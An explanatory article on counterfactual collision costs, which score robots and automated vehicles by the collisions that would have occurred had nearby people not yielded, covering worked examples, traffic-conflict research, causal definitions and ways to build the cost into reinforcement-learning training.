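# Counterfactual collision costs: scoring an agent as if the people around it did not react

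## Why count collisions that did not happen?

A counterfactual collision cost is a penalty engineers give a robot or automated vehicle for collisions that would have happened if the people around it had not moved out of its way. They use it in training to shape how the machine learns to move, and in evaluation as part of its safety score.

Most safety records are based on actual collisions, on the road or in simulation. A low count is good whatever the cause, but what it implies about future collisions depends on why it is low. The agent (the robot or vehicle being trained or tested) may be avoiding people, or people may be avoiding the agent by slowing, stopping or stepping aside, which a collision count does not record. One way to distinguish these cases is to count counterfactual collisions, which are the contacts that would have happened if the other person had not reacted to the agent.

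### One encounter, counted twice

A pedestrian and a delivery robot are heading for the same point on paths at right angles. The pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and is 4.2 m from the point. The robot drives at 1.0 m/s and is 3.0 m from it, so each is three seconds away. They collide if their centres come within 0.5 m of each other.

After one second she notices the robot and slows to 0.9 m/s, while the robot holds its speed. At that moment she has 2.8 m to go and the robot has 2.0 m. The distance d between their centres, s seconds later, follows from Pythagoras:

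d² = (2.8 − 0.9s)² + (2.0 − s)²

This is smallest when s is 4.52/1.81, about 2.5 seconds after she slows, when d is about 0.74 m. The robot is then half a metre past the crossing point and she is just over half a metre short of it. They do not touch, so the actual collision count is 0.

If she had not slowed and everything else had stayed the same, both would have reached the crossing point at three seconds. Their centres would have been within 0.5 m of each other from about 2.7 seconds on, so the counterfactual collision count is 1.

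| Time from start | Distance between centres, as it happened | Distance had she not slowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.16 m | 5.16 m |
| 1 s | 3.44 m | 3.44 m |
| 2 s | 2.15 m | 1.72 m |
| 3 s | 1.00 m | 0 m (contact from about 2.7 s) |
| 3.5 s | 0.74 m | – |

The robot behaves identically in both columns, so the safety margin comes entirely from the pedestrian slowing down, and it was small. If she had made the same change of speed about 0.65 seconds later, it would not have been enough, and she would have had to brake harder. Slowing down also delayed her arrival at the crossing point by 1.1 seconds.

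Suppose instead that the robot halves its speed after one second and she keeps walking at 1.4 m/s. They pass about 0.94 m apart. The actual collision count is again 0, but now the counterfactual count is also 0, because there was no reaction to remove. If we count only actual collisions, the robot that slowed and the robot that drove on score the same, and if we also reward short travel times, the robot that drove on scores better.

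The calculation needs a reference path, which is the course we assume the pedestrian would have followed had she not reacted. Here we assume she would have kept her speed and direction, but other reference paths could be used.

### How reward leads an agent to rely on people who yield

Nobody has to program a robot to drive on regardless. Reinforcement learning can produce that behaviour without anyone intending it.

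Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, usually in simulation. At each time step the agent receives an observation (its own position and speed, its goal, the positions of people nearby) and takes an action, such as a new velocity. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. After each action the training program returns a number, the reward, and over millions of steps the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. Some methods add a second number, the cost, and track it separately. The policy should then collect as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost within a limit that the designers choose. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train robots this way in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*. They argue that reward alone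 merges everything into one total, so designers cannot keep the safety part within a chosen range.

In their simulator, the robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and 2 points for every metre of progress towards it, and loses 20 points for a collision. None of these terms depends on whether the robot or the people around it acted to avoid a collision.

The people in such a simulation are part of the agent's environment, which the agent acts in and training does not change. In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) explain that the crowd follows a fixed policy unknown to their robot, and only the robot's policy learns. To the learning algorithm, a pedestrian who steps aside is therefore a regular feature of the world, like the grip of the floor. If every simulated pedestrian always yields, the robot reaches its goal sooner by driving straight at people and never incurs the 20-point loss.

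Leaving aside the points for progress, suppose the robot loses half a point by giving way, because it collects its reward for reaching the goal later. Giving way then scores 9.5. Pushing through scores 10 if the pedestrian yields and −20 if she does not, which averages 10 − 30p, where p is the probability that she does not yield. Pushing through therefore scores higher on average whenever p is below 1 in 60. Among real pedestrians p could easily be higher than that, and the penalty would then deter the robot from pushing through. In a simulation where everybody yields, p is zero and the robot never incurs the penalty, so raising it from 20 points to 2,000 would make no difference.

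Nishimura and Yonetani describe the situation as a social dilemma. Robot and crowd both do reasonably well if each gives way to the other, but the robot does better still if it pushes ahead and the crowd gives way. In their account, a crowd that has to make room too often eventually runs out of room, and then everyone is worse off, including the robot. In a simulator where yielding never fails, the robot still gains by pushing ahead but never faces that outcome.

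In *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulate pedestrians who avoid one another but not the robot. They say they did this to keep the robot from learning "an extremely aggressive policy" that forces everyone to yield and still earns a high reward. This is their reason for the design, not an experimental finding.

In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot among reactive people, meaning simulated pedestrians who take the robot into account when they move, and then tested it over 1,250 runs in each of several kinds of crowd. The robot collided in 0.80% of runs among reactive people. With the same policy, it collided in 40.48% of runs among non-reactive people, who took account of each other but not of the robot. The second test is harsh, with 20 pedestrians in a 12 m square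 all ignoring the robot, but no one could have predicted its collision rate from the rate among reactive people.

Agents that don't learn can also depend on people reacting to them. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested ORCA, a rule-based method that assumes each party will do its share of the avoiding. ORCA had no collisions in 500 test cases when the simulated people could see the robot, but it collided in 57% of the cases when they could not.

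### The traffic conflict

Road-safety researchers knew the weaknesses of collision counts decades before these simulators existed. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018), an observer's manual from Lund University, lists several. Accidents are rare and partly random, so one year's count at a junction is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Gathering enough of them takes a long time, during which the traffic changes and people get hurt. Many accidents go unreported, particularly those involving vulnerable road users. Accident records usually give the outcome but little reliable information about what led up to it.

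In the late 1960s a team at General Motors tried observing conflicts between road users instead of waiting for accidents. A workshop in Oslo defined the term "traffic conflict" in September 1977, and Amundsen and Hydén (1977) edited its papers as *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Traffic Conflicts*. As Laureshyn and Várhelyi quote the definition, a traffic conflict is "an observable situation" in which two or more road users come so close in space and time that there is "a risk of collision if their movements remain unchanged". Oppe (1983), in *Joint International Study for the Calibration of Traffic Conflict Techniques*, gives the same wording and origin, but *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) credits the definition to P. Cooper, also in 1977.

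The definition already ends with a counterfactual. A roadside observer who sees a cyclist brake has to judge what would have happened if the cyclist had not braked. The Swedish technique formally requires this judgment, because it counts an encounter as a conflict only if the road users are on a collision course, meaning they will collide unless one of them takes evasive action. The observer notes who acted first, how fast that person was going and how much time was left before the projected collision. In the encounter above, the observer would record that the pedestrian acted first, at about 5 km/h, with two seconds left. The technique rates conflicts as more severe at higher speeds and shorter times, so this one would rank near the mild end.

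The 1977 definition holds the movements of both parties fixed, whereas a counterfactual collision cost holds only the other person's movement fixed and uses the agent's actual movement. The two give the same result for the robot that drove on at 1.0 m/s, but not for the robot that halved its speed. That robot and the pedestrian were on a collision course for the first second, so a traffic observer could record a conflict, but there is no counterfactual collision to count because the robot resolved the conflict itself. The change makes sense because traffic engineers mostly want to know whether a junction is dangerous, while someone who trains or tests a robot wants to know what the robot contributes to the danger.

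### What is in dispute

One dispute is about realism, because people do react, and a score that assumes they don't may count collisions that would never have happened. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work, saying their assumption that people never react to the robot "does not hold".

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical case in which one of the company's automated cars starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and drives on, so the vehicle behind never has to slow. If engineers then simulate what the car would have done without the operator, but keep the following vehicle on its recorded path, the two may collide in the simulation, even though the following driver would probably have braked as well. Waymo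 therefore models how other road users would respond before it counts a contact. It still counts the contacts that remain, and 29 of the 47 in its report on more than 6.1 million miles of driving happened only in simulation. Yao and colleagues, however, defend training with people who do not react, arguing that some real pedestrians will not notice a robot, for instance because they are looking at their phones.

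An agent that expects nobody to make way can also be too cautious, because it has to find gaps that are large enough without anyone's help. In simulations by Santjoko and colleagues, a robot trained among non-reactive people travelled 16.19 m on average to reach its goal through a crowd of reactive people, while a robot trained among reactive people travelled 10.66 m. The cautious robot had no collisions in that crowd, but the other had very few, so travelling about half as far again was too much for such a small improvement. Excess caution can be a worse problem in dense crowds. Nishimura and Yonetani describe the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner rates every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops or takes needless detours.

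Even a correct count does not show how serious an encounter was or who should have given way. The pedestrian in the example slowed by about a third and lost a second. People routinely do as much for one another on busy pavements, yet her encounter adds 1 to the count, the same as one in which somebody has to leap aside. Traffic researchers have had a similar debate about what observed conflicts show. Oppe argued that the value of observing conflicts lies in detecting safety problems, whether or not the method predicts accident numbers correctly. Laureshyn and Várhelyi report a strong statistical relation between serious conflicts and police-reported accidents, but they also warn that converting observed conflicts into expected accidents is not very accurate. A counterfactual collision score might likewise forecast harm, though that use would need much stronger evidence, or it might only measure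 how much of the avoiding an agent leaves to other people.

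## What does "if the other person had not reacted" mean?

The crossing encounter gets a counterfactual collision count of 1 if "had she not reacted" means that the pedestrian would have kept her speed and direction. The phrase can also mean other things, some of which give a count of 0.

### The definition

A person's movement depends on where she is going, on her surroundings, on what the agent does and on chance. We can write this as

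h = f(g, e, a, u)

where h is her path, g her goal, e the scene (walls, kerbs, other people), a what she perceives of the agent, and u everything else that affects how she walks, such as whether she happens to look up. If we keep g, e and u as they were and take the agent out of what she responds to, we get her reference path:

h* = f(g, e, none, u)

A counterfactual collision occurs if the agent's path r comes within the contact distance D of her reference path at the same moment:

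|h*(t) − r(t)| < D for some time t

In the crossing encounter D is 0.5 m.

The other person moves as if the robot were absent, but the robot is still physically there and can collide with her. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this kind of partial removal. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) explains that researchers sometimes want the direct effect of a treatment, without the part that works through an intermediate variable. They ask what the outcome would be if the treatment were given but the intermediate variable kept the value it would have had without the treatment. Here the treatment is the robot's presence, the intermediate variable is the person's movement, and the outcome is contact.

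Pearl computes any counterfactual in three steps. In the first, abduction, we use what happened to infer what we cannot see, here the other person's goal and the chance factors. In the second, action, we change the model as little as possible to make the "if" true, here by deleting the robot from the inputs to her movement. In the third, prediction, we run the changed model forward and check for contact.

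Abduction is easy in a simulator, because the program can store every goal and random draw and reuse them. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) does this in reinforcement learning. It models each new state of the world as a fixed function of the last state, the agent's action and a noise term, then reruns events with the same noise and a different action. On a real pavement nobody has a record of the noise, so the accuracy of the answer depends on how well we guess her goal and habits.

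More data would not fully solve this. *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (2019) sorts drivers into four types by what would happen to them with and without an evasive action. A "safe" driver avoids a crash either way, a "doomed" driver crashes either way, a "normal" driver avoids a crash only by acting, and an "incompetent" driver crashes only because he acts. We see each driver act or not act, never both. According to the paper, even knowing how often drivers crash when they act and when they don't would not be enough to work out the share of normal drivers without further assumptions about causes.

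Counterfactual counts can also miss collisions involving the incompetent type. If a pedestrian steps aside into the robot's path and is hit, the actual collision count is 1, but the counterfactual count is 0 because she would have been safe had she kept walking. A safety score therefore needs both counts.

### Four versions of the crossing encounter

The definition leaves several assumptions up to whoever applies it. The rows below share the same first second of the encounter and differ only in the assumptions about what follows.

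| Assumption | Closest distance between centres | Counterfactual count |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps walking at 1.4 m/s and the robot repeats its path | 0 m | 1 |
| She stops at a door after 3.0 m and the robot repeats its path | 1.20 m | 0 |
| She keeps the speed she had at 1.5 s, which is 0.9 m/s, and the robot repeats its path | 0.74 m | 0 |
| She keeps walking at 1.4 m/s and the robot brakes from 2 s | 0.75 m | 0 |

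### Where she was going

Suppose she means to go through a door 3.0 m along her path. She would stop there, 1.2 m short of the crossing point, even if there were no robot, so the robot would pass safely in front of her. A constant-velocity model moves her past the door and into the robot, so it predicts a collision that would not have happened.

During the first second, a pedestrian heading for the door walks exactly like one who means to walk past it. A longer recording can help us tell which she intended. If she slows for the robot and then walks past the door, she probably wasn't going there, and we can use that in the abduction step. A program that calculates the score at the moment she slows can't use this evidence.

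Traffic researchers have the same problem with cars. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, cite repeated findings that it is a poor assumption that people will keep a constant speed and heading where the road layout, the manoeuvre or a traffic light makes them change speed or direction anyway. For example, a car turning right has to slow down whether or not a cyclist is there.

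Their alternative is to record "unhindered" road users, who made the same manoeuvre with nobody in their way. They assume that a driver or cyclist would have carried on like the unhindered ones whose paths were similar up to that point. Usually several are similar, and each supplies a possible future, so the result is a probability of collision. If half the unhindered walkers whose paths were similar to our pedestrian's went in at the door, her encounter would count as half a collision.

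Johnsson and Laureshyn applied this to all 417 encounters between right-turning motor vehicles and cyclists during 24 hours at a junction in Spain. In 69% of them, somebody took evasive action although none of the predicted paths led to a collision. In only 15% was there both an evasive action and some probability of a collision. Among 142 more serious events, picked by hand from about six weeks of video, the figures were 48% and 34%.

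These results suggest that people often adjust when no collision is coming, so a program that counts every reaction as a collision avoided would count far too many. The exact percentages are less certain because the method probably misses some collisions. It registers one only if the two centre points come within 0.8 m of each other, and a cyclist can touch the side of a car when the centres are further apart than that.

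### When she began to react

In the definition, her reference path matches her actual path until she first responds to the agent, so anyone who extrapolates it from a recording has to find that moment. If we extrapolate from her speed at any time in the first second, she continues at 1.4 m/s and collides with the agent. If we use a later speed, she continues at 0.9 m/s because she has already slowed down to avoid the agent. The reference path then includes the reaction it is supposed to exclude, and the collision count drops to 0.

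Johnsson and Laureshyn therefore make their last prediction one video frame before the evasive action starts. To find the start, their program compares the latest 1.67 seconds of a road user's path with each unhindered path. Two paths count as similar if they are on average no more than 0.75 m apart, and the program marks the start of evasion when no similar path is left.

They checked the program against four experienced observers on 29 encounters at the Spanish junction. It was 0.1 seconds early on average, but single errors ranged from 2.3 seconds too early to 1.2 seconds too late. In the crossing encounter, being 1.2 seconds late would turn a 1 into a 0 under constant velocity. The researchers also chose these encounters because the evasive action was easy to see, unlike our pedestrian's. If unhindered walkers all kept to 1.4 m/s, the average gap between her path and theirs would never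 exceed about 0.42 m, so a program with these settings, which suit cars and bicycles, would not detect her slowing.

It is even harder to say what people would have done if they have just reacted to someone else. Johnsson and Laureshyn describe a car that brakes for one cyclist and then again for a second. Once the driver has braked for the first, he is no longer unhindered, and the recordings don't show how he would have driven on from there. The definition still applies, because the first cyclist belongs to the scene and stays in it when we remove the second, but there is no reference path to use. About 40% of the serious events involved more than one interaction, compared with 19% of ordinary encounters, so the method works less well for serious events.

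We also have to choose how much of the reaction to remove. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong's *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* defines a "close encounter" as one that ended without a crash but would have ended in one if the evasive action had been one step weaker. Our pedestrian slowed to 0.9 m/s but only needed to slow to about 1.04 m/s to avoid contact, so a reaction about three-quarters as strong would have been just enough.

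Davis and colleagues also work out what would have happened if drivers had braked as people typically do when surprised. They use five pairs of cars on Interstate 94, in which each following driver had to brake at between 1.9 and 5.2 m/s² to avoid the car in front. If the followers had not braked at all, all five would have hit the car in front, so the counterfactual collision count is 5. With a range of braking strengths based on earlier tests of surprised drivers, the expected number of crashes is 0.142, nearly all from one pair.

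Five pairs are too few to support a general ratio between the two numbers. But they show that a counterfactual collision count measures how often somebody had to act to avoid a collision, not how many crashes to expect. The count includes the many times when almost anyone would have acted well enough.

### What the agent does in the meantime

So far the robot has repeated the path it actually took. Now suppose that its policy keeps running in the counterfactual and can respond to a pedestrian who does not slow. At two seconds the robot detects that she is still coming and brakes at 2 m/s². It is 1.0 m from the crossing point and needs 0.25 m to stop, so it stops 0.75 m short, half a second before she walks across in front of it, and there is no contact. Braking would have prevented contact as long as it began before about 2.25 seconds.

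In the actual encounter, the robot had no reason to brake, because the pedestrian had already slowed. Its recorded path is partly a result of her reaction. If we delete her reaction but keep the robot's path, we combine a pedestrian who does not yield with a robot that drives as if she had yielded.

Suppose two robots both hold their speed when a pedestrian slows. If she had kept walking, one would have braked at two seconds and the other would have hit her. Their recorded paths are identical, so replaying those paths as if she had kept walking gives each robot a collision count of 1. Running their policies instead gives 0 for the robot that would have braked and 1 for the other. Only this second method tests whether a robot depends on her yielding, because it lets the robot respond when she doesn't yield.

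In the definition, we replace the recorded path r with r*, the path the policy produces when it responds to h*. Computing r* requires the agent's software and a simulator, while the simpler version needs only recorded positions. The simpler version also tests whether her slowing kept them apart on the path the robot took, which is a reasonable question. If a robot waits until two seconds to brake, she has to decide whether to slow without knowing that it can still brake.

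In *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, Hart and Knoll (2020) test a learned policy for merging onto a motorway before a simulated car may use it. Their program copies the current traffic several times and, in each copy, replaces one nearby vehicle with one that brakes, holds its speed or accelerates regardless of what happens around it. The learned policy drives in every copy, and the program counts how often the car collides. If the average collision rate is above a set limit, a simpler lane-following program takes over.

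Hart and Knoll simulate only one second ahead. That is too short for our example, because even if the pedestrian had walked on instead of slowing, she and the robot would still have been 1.72 m apart one second later. Hart and Knoll also skip abduction. Their replacement vehicles follow preset accelerations rather than the course a particular driver was on, so the test shows how well the policy performs when drivers don't react, but not what would have happened in any one encounter.

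### One encounter or a whole simulation

Many researchers simulate entire episodes with an agent among non-reactive people and count the collisions. This count resembles a counterfactual collision count, but it measures how the agent would do in a world where nobody reacts to it, whereas a counterfactual about one encounter concerns a particular person who did react.

Suppose that in the door example, half the pedestrians are heading for the door and half are walking on to the crossing point. Only those walking on have a reason to slow for the robot. If we run many episodes in which nobody reacts and the robot never brakes, it hits half the pedestrians. But if we have seen a pedestrian slow down, we know that she was walking on, so the probability that she would have been hit is 1, while for a pedestrian who kept her speed and went in at the door it is 0. We could not learn this about either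 of them from any number of runs with non-reactive pedestrians, because the information comes from what they actually did.

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, makes the same point with a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing a coin toss correctly and loses one for guessing wrong. In experiments, heads and tails would each win half the time, so the player's guess would appear to make no difference. But a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost. Pearl complains that most work on reinforcement learning does not make this distinction.

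The two methods agree on average in the door example, but they may not in longer episodes. Once a non-reactive person walks on where a real one would have waited, everyone nearby ends up in a different position, and the encounters that follow have no counterpart in the original run. So the high collision rate that Santjoko and colleagues found among non-reactive people is not necessarily the share of runs among reactive people in which somebody's reaction saved the robot from a collision. To find that share, they would have had to take each run among reactive people and remove the reactions one encounter at a time.

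### Why it is not a worst case

A person who does not react keeps doing what she was already doing. A worst-case analysis instead lets her do anything she physically can, including walking into the robot. The robot that stopped 0.75 m short would then fail too, because she could turn and bump into it, and almost no robot that works near people would pass.

Removing a reaction is easily confused with steering someone towards a collision. In *CounterScene*, Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) generate dangerous traffic scenes for testing automated cars. They start from a safe scene, pick the vehicle whose behaviour seems to be keeping it safe and ask, "What if the critical agent did not wait?" Although this sounds like removing a reaction, their program draws the chosen vehicle towards the point where the two paths cross and shrinks the difference between the two arrival times towards zero.

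If a driver was waiting for the other car, matching their arrival times may come close to what would have happened if he hadn't waited. If the gap had some other cause, matching arrival times does more than remove a reaction. Suppose our pedestrian had been walking at 1.0 m/s all along and never noticed the robot. She would have passed about 0.85 m behind it, and since she didn't react, the counterfactual count would be 0. A program that matches arrival times would speed her up to 1.4 m/s and get a collision.

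Jing and colleagues report collisions in 22.7% of their longer simulations, compared with 12.3% for the strongest earlier method. The higher rate is a good result for a tool meant to produce hard tests, and their program penalises jerky, implausible driving. But the rate does not measure how often a collision would follow if drivers simply failed to wait.

### Why it does not assign blame

If the pedestrian had been crossing against a red light, the robot would still get a count of 1, because every distance in the calculation would be the same. The count shows that her slowing down prevented contact, but not that the robot should have slowed instead.

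In ordinary accidents too, someone can cause an accident without being at fault. Davis and Swenson (2006), in *Collective responsibility for freeway rear-ending accidents?*, explain that deciding whether an event caused a road accident often means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the event. By this test, more than one event can count as a cause. If neither the pedestrian nor the robot had slowed, they would have collided, and either could have prevented the collision by slowing.

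*Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) includes a simulated crash in which one car merges into a lane after another car there has begun to brake. The simulations show that the crash would not have happened without the merge, and that the other car would have hit a third vehicle if it had not braked. The second result is a good reason not to blame the driver who braked, but a count of collisions between the first two cars would omit it.

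Some counterfactuals directly change only what the agent does. A perturbation cost uses this kind of counterfactual to measure how far the agent's behaviour altered someone's path. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find robot movements that people would rate as more competent. Vaskov and colleagues come closest to measuring responsibility. They compare the learned policy with a default safe policy, such as braking, and penalise the agent only for how much worse it does than the default would have done in the same circumstances.

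The difference matters when someone steps out so close to the robot that no braking could prevent contact, and then jumps back in time. A counterfactual collision cost penalizes the robot for this. If we also asked whether the default policy would have avoided her had she not jumped back, we would find that it would not have, and we could drop the penalty. In the crossing encounter, the default policy would have avoided the pedestrian, so the penalty would stand. This would be true even if the pedestrian had been crossing on red, because neither calculation includes a rule about who has to give way.

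## How is the assumption built into training?

Robots in crowd simulators may train for 20 million time steps, so a program has to apply the no-reaction assumption with little computation and without anyone checking the result. Designers can build the assumption into the simulated people, who then never react to the robot, or into a penalty for entering the places people are heading for. They can also run short side simulations in which people stop reacting, or replay recorded traffic, which cannot react. Depending on the method, people may never make way for the agent during training, or they may do so often and the agent loses points when they do.

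### People who never react to the robot

Many studies of robots in crowds use CrowdNav, a simulator that Chen and colleagues built for *Crowd-Robot Interaction*. Its simulated people start on a circle with a radius of 4 m and walk to the opposite side, so their paths cross near the middle. ORCA steers them, and in the invisible-robot setting it makes each person avoid the other people but not the robot.

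In h = f(g, e, a, u), the simulator sets a to "none" for everyone throughout the run. Counterfactual collisions then become actual collisions in the simulation, so the ordinary collision penalty covers them and designers don't need a separate cost.

Chen and colleagues made the robot invisible to the people around it because they wanted a clean test of how well it anticipates people it cannot influence. They considered the visible setting more realistic. Their reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. In the visible setting only, they also penalize the robot for coming within 0.2 m of someone. The penalty rises from 0 at that distance to 0.1 at contact.

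Later researchers kept the invisible robot. Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano (2023), in *Improving robot navigation in crowded environments using intrinsic rewards*, use it with ten simulated people and point out that the robot then has to do all the avoiding. They say they kept the definitions of earlier CrowdNav studies to make comparisons fair, which helps to explain why the setting has lasted.

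Liu and colleagues defended the assumption as a guard against aggressive policies, and a rough calculation with Chen's reward suggests their concern is reasonable. That reward loses about 10% of its value for each second of delay if the robot's preferred speed is 1 m/s. Reaching the goal after 10 seconds is therefore worth 0.35 at the start, and reaching it after 11 seconds is worth 0.31. A collision after 5 seconds subtracts 0.15. If pushing through saves one second, it scores better on average as long as fewer than about 7% of people fail to yield. In cross-tests by Yao and colleagues, robots trained among reactive people often hit people who ignored them, which also supports the argument.

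It is less convincing for the reward that Liu and colleagues used, because they also penalise the robot for entering a position where they predict a person will be. The penalty is 10 points if the prediction is one time step ahead, and it halves with each further step. Reaching the goal earns 10 points. A robot that forced its way through a reactive crowd could therefore lose more than it gained, provided the predictor forecast that people would keep walking.

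A robot that is invisible during training also never meets a person who slows down for it, so it cannot learn what to do when someone does. It never meets someone who steps aside into its path either, the pedestrian equivalent of the "incompetent" driver. Stopping doesn't make it safe in simulation, because people who ignore it can still walk into it.

How hard it is to navigate among people who don't react to the robot depends on the crowd. The best policy that Chen and colleagues trained reached its goal in all 500 tests where people couldn't see the robot. Liu and colleagues used crowds of up to 20 people in a 12 m square, who sometimes changed destination, and their best policy succeeded in 89% of tests. A version that received everyone's true positions for the next five steps succeeded in 90%, so better short-range prediction would hardly have helped.

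### A cost for entering people's predicted paths

A collision penalty gives the learning algorithm little feedback once collisions become rare. Yao and colleagues therefore add an intrusion cost, which the robot incurs more often and usually before anything serious happens. They also make the robot invisible to the people around it during training, so those people don't react to it.

Their program draws circles around each person and checks whether the centre of the robot lies inside one. The circle around the person's current position has the radius

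r₁ = robot's radius + person's radius + 0.25 m

and the circles around the positions predicted for the next two time steps have the radius

r₂ = robot's radius + person's radius + δ

where δ allows for prediction error. The program adjusts δ by a method called adaptive conformal inference. At every step it compares where the person is now with where it had predicted she would be. If the error was larger than δ, it adds 0.9γ to δ, and otherwise it subtracts 0.1γ, where γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ at 0.1, δ grows by 9 cm after a prediction that was too far off and shrinks by 1 cm after one that was close enough. These changes balance when one error in ten is larger than δ, so the circle should contain the person's true position about 90% of the time. Yao and colleagues run three versions with different values of γ and favour whichever has been doing best. For predictions one to five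 steps ahead, they measured coverage between 90.2% and 92.3%.

The cost at each time step is 2.5 times the deepest intrusion in metres, taken over all people and circles. The robot incurs this cost when it is where somebody will be one or two steps later, even if it would have moved on by then. This differs slightly from a counterfactual collision, which requires the robot and the person to be in the same place at the same time.

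#### How the limit works

Yao and colleagues limit this cost instead of subtracting it from the reward at a fixed rate. If R and C are the reward and cost at each step and d is the limit on an episode's average total cost, the task is to

maximise E[ΣR] subject to E[ΣC] = d

The usual way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a price. We write

L = E[ΣR] − λ(E[ΣC] − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the number of reward points that one unit of cost is worth. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and changing the price. If C̄ is the average cost of recent episodes and η a small step size, the update is

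λ ← λ + η(C̄ − d)

Suppose the limit is 0.4, the robot currently averages 0.9 and η is 0.1. At that average, each update raises λ by 0.05. λ keeps rising, and with it the penalty for intrusions, until the average comes down to the limit. If the average falls below 0.4, λ falls too, and the robot can act more boldly.

The price enters the learning step through the "advantage" of an action, which is an estimate of how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. Yao and colleagues train one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost, which gives them an advantage for each, A_R and A_C. They combine them as

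A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Reward and cost count equally at λ = 1, while cost has 90% of the weight at λ = 9. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy updates from growing as λ rises.

With this limit, the robot collided in 2.93% of test runs, compared with 5.92% for a robot with the same network and uncertainty estimates but no limit. The share of time it spent in places where people were about to be fell from 8.81% to 2.72%. Nobody in these tests reacted to the robot, so the improvement cannot have come from people making way. Loosening the limit from 0.4 to 1.2 made the robot faster but raised the share of time it spent in those places from 2.73% to 7.31%.

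However, the limit applies to the average across encounters, so a robot can stay within it by intruding badly on a few people and leaving everyone else alone.

#### When a prediction includes the reaction

Whether the intrusion cost assumes that people won't react depends on the predictor. Suppose that in the crossing encounter the robot's radius is 0.2 m and the pedestrian's is 0.3 m, so the contact distance is still 0.5 m. Each time step is 0.25 s, the predictor assumes constant velocity, and δ stays at Yao and colleagues' starting values of 0.1 m for one step ahead and 0.2 m for two.

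| What happens after one second | Counterfactual count | Total intrusion cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot halves its speed and she keeps walking | 0 | 0 |
| The robot drives on and she slows from 1.4 to 0.9 m/s | 1 | about 1.6 |
| The robot drives on and she slows from 1.4 to 0.7 m/s | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows show the problem. The robot behaves identically in both, but the robot's cost disappears when she makes more of an effort. The predictor uses her speed after she has slowed, so its prediction already includes her reaction. A prediction from just before she slowed would have put her in the robot's path, but contact was still 1.7 seconds away, and two steps cover only half a second.

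A prediction can stand in for a no-reaction assumption only if it starts before the person reacts, extends as far as the conflict, and comes from a model that doesn't predict that people will yield. Liu and colleagues met the last condition by training their predictor on paths from their own simulator, where nobody reacts to the robot. If they had trained it on people who made way for robots, it might have learned to predict that people walk more slowly near a robot, and the predicted circles would have moved out of the robot's way before anyone had reacted.

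The risk is greatest with models that forecast the agent's movements together with everyone else's. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) argue that such models assume idealised cooperation and become unreliable when someone doesn't cooperate. Their method therefore predicts the agent's path separately from everyone else's.

None of this affects training while the robot is invisible, because people do not yield to it, so the predictor has no yielding to learn. It would matter if designers used the same cost in a reactive crowd or to score a robot on a real pavement.

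### Branching the simulation

A simulator can also calculate counterfactual collisions directly while people react as usual. Hart and Knoll copy traffic in a similar way, but to check a policy after training. The version below follows from the definition. None of the training studies described here uses it, so the arguments for and against it rest on reasoning, not results.

People react to the robot in the main run. At every time step t, the program does the following:

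1. It saves the state of the simulation, including everyone's position, speed and goal, the state of the random number generator and any memory the robot's network carries from step to step.
2. It makes a copy and removes the robot from what people respond to there. They still avoid one another.
3. It runs the robot's policy in the copy for H seconds.
4. If the robot touches somebody in the copy, it sets the cost c(t) to 1, and otherwise to 0.
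5. It discards the copy, adds c(t) to the record of the main run and lets the main run continue.

In the definition's notation, c(t) is 1 if |h*(t + s) − r*(t + s)| < D for some person and some s between 0 and H. Training maximises the expected total reward while keeping the expected total of c(t) below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier can enforce this limit, as before.

Because the policy keeps running in the copy, the robot from earlier that would have braked at two seconds incurs no cost, while the one that would have driven on incurs a cost.

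#### One encounter, eight charges

For the robot that never brakes, with H at two seconds and a time step of 0.25 seconds, the first copy to show a contact starts at 0.75 seconds. The copies that start at each later step up to 2.5 seconds also show a contact, so one encounter produces eight penalties.

A simulated pedestrian who no longer responds to the robot goes back to her preferred speed of 1.4 m/s. The copies that start after she has slowed therefore test whether she can stop making way yet. From 2.75 seconds on she can, because she is already far enough behind to miss the robot even at that speed.

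If the program adds up all eight penalties, a long, slow approach costs more than a sudden one, even though the sudden one leaves the other person less time. One remedy is to apply the penalty once per person and reset it when the two have moved apart. The input to the network that estimates future cost must then show who has already incurred a penalty, since otherwise situations that look identical to the network would sometimes cost 1 and sometimes 0. A cruder remedy is to divide each penalty by the number of steps in the window. With eight steps, the total comes to 1, but longer encounters still cost more.

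#### What the robot practises

In the main run everyone yields, so the robot never practises braking for a person who keeps coming. That situation arises only in the copies. If the program uses the copies only to calculate c(t), the learning algorithm penalises the robot's actions in the main run for contacts that its actions in the copy helped to cause. The robot can then learn to avoid situations in which it relies on others, but not how to brake once it is in one. To teach it both, designers would have to add the steps from the copies to the training data and penalise the contacts there too.

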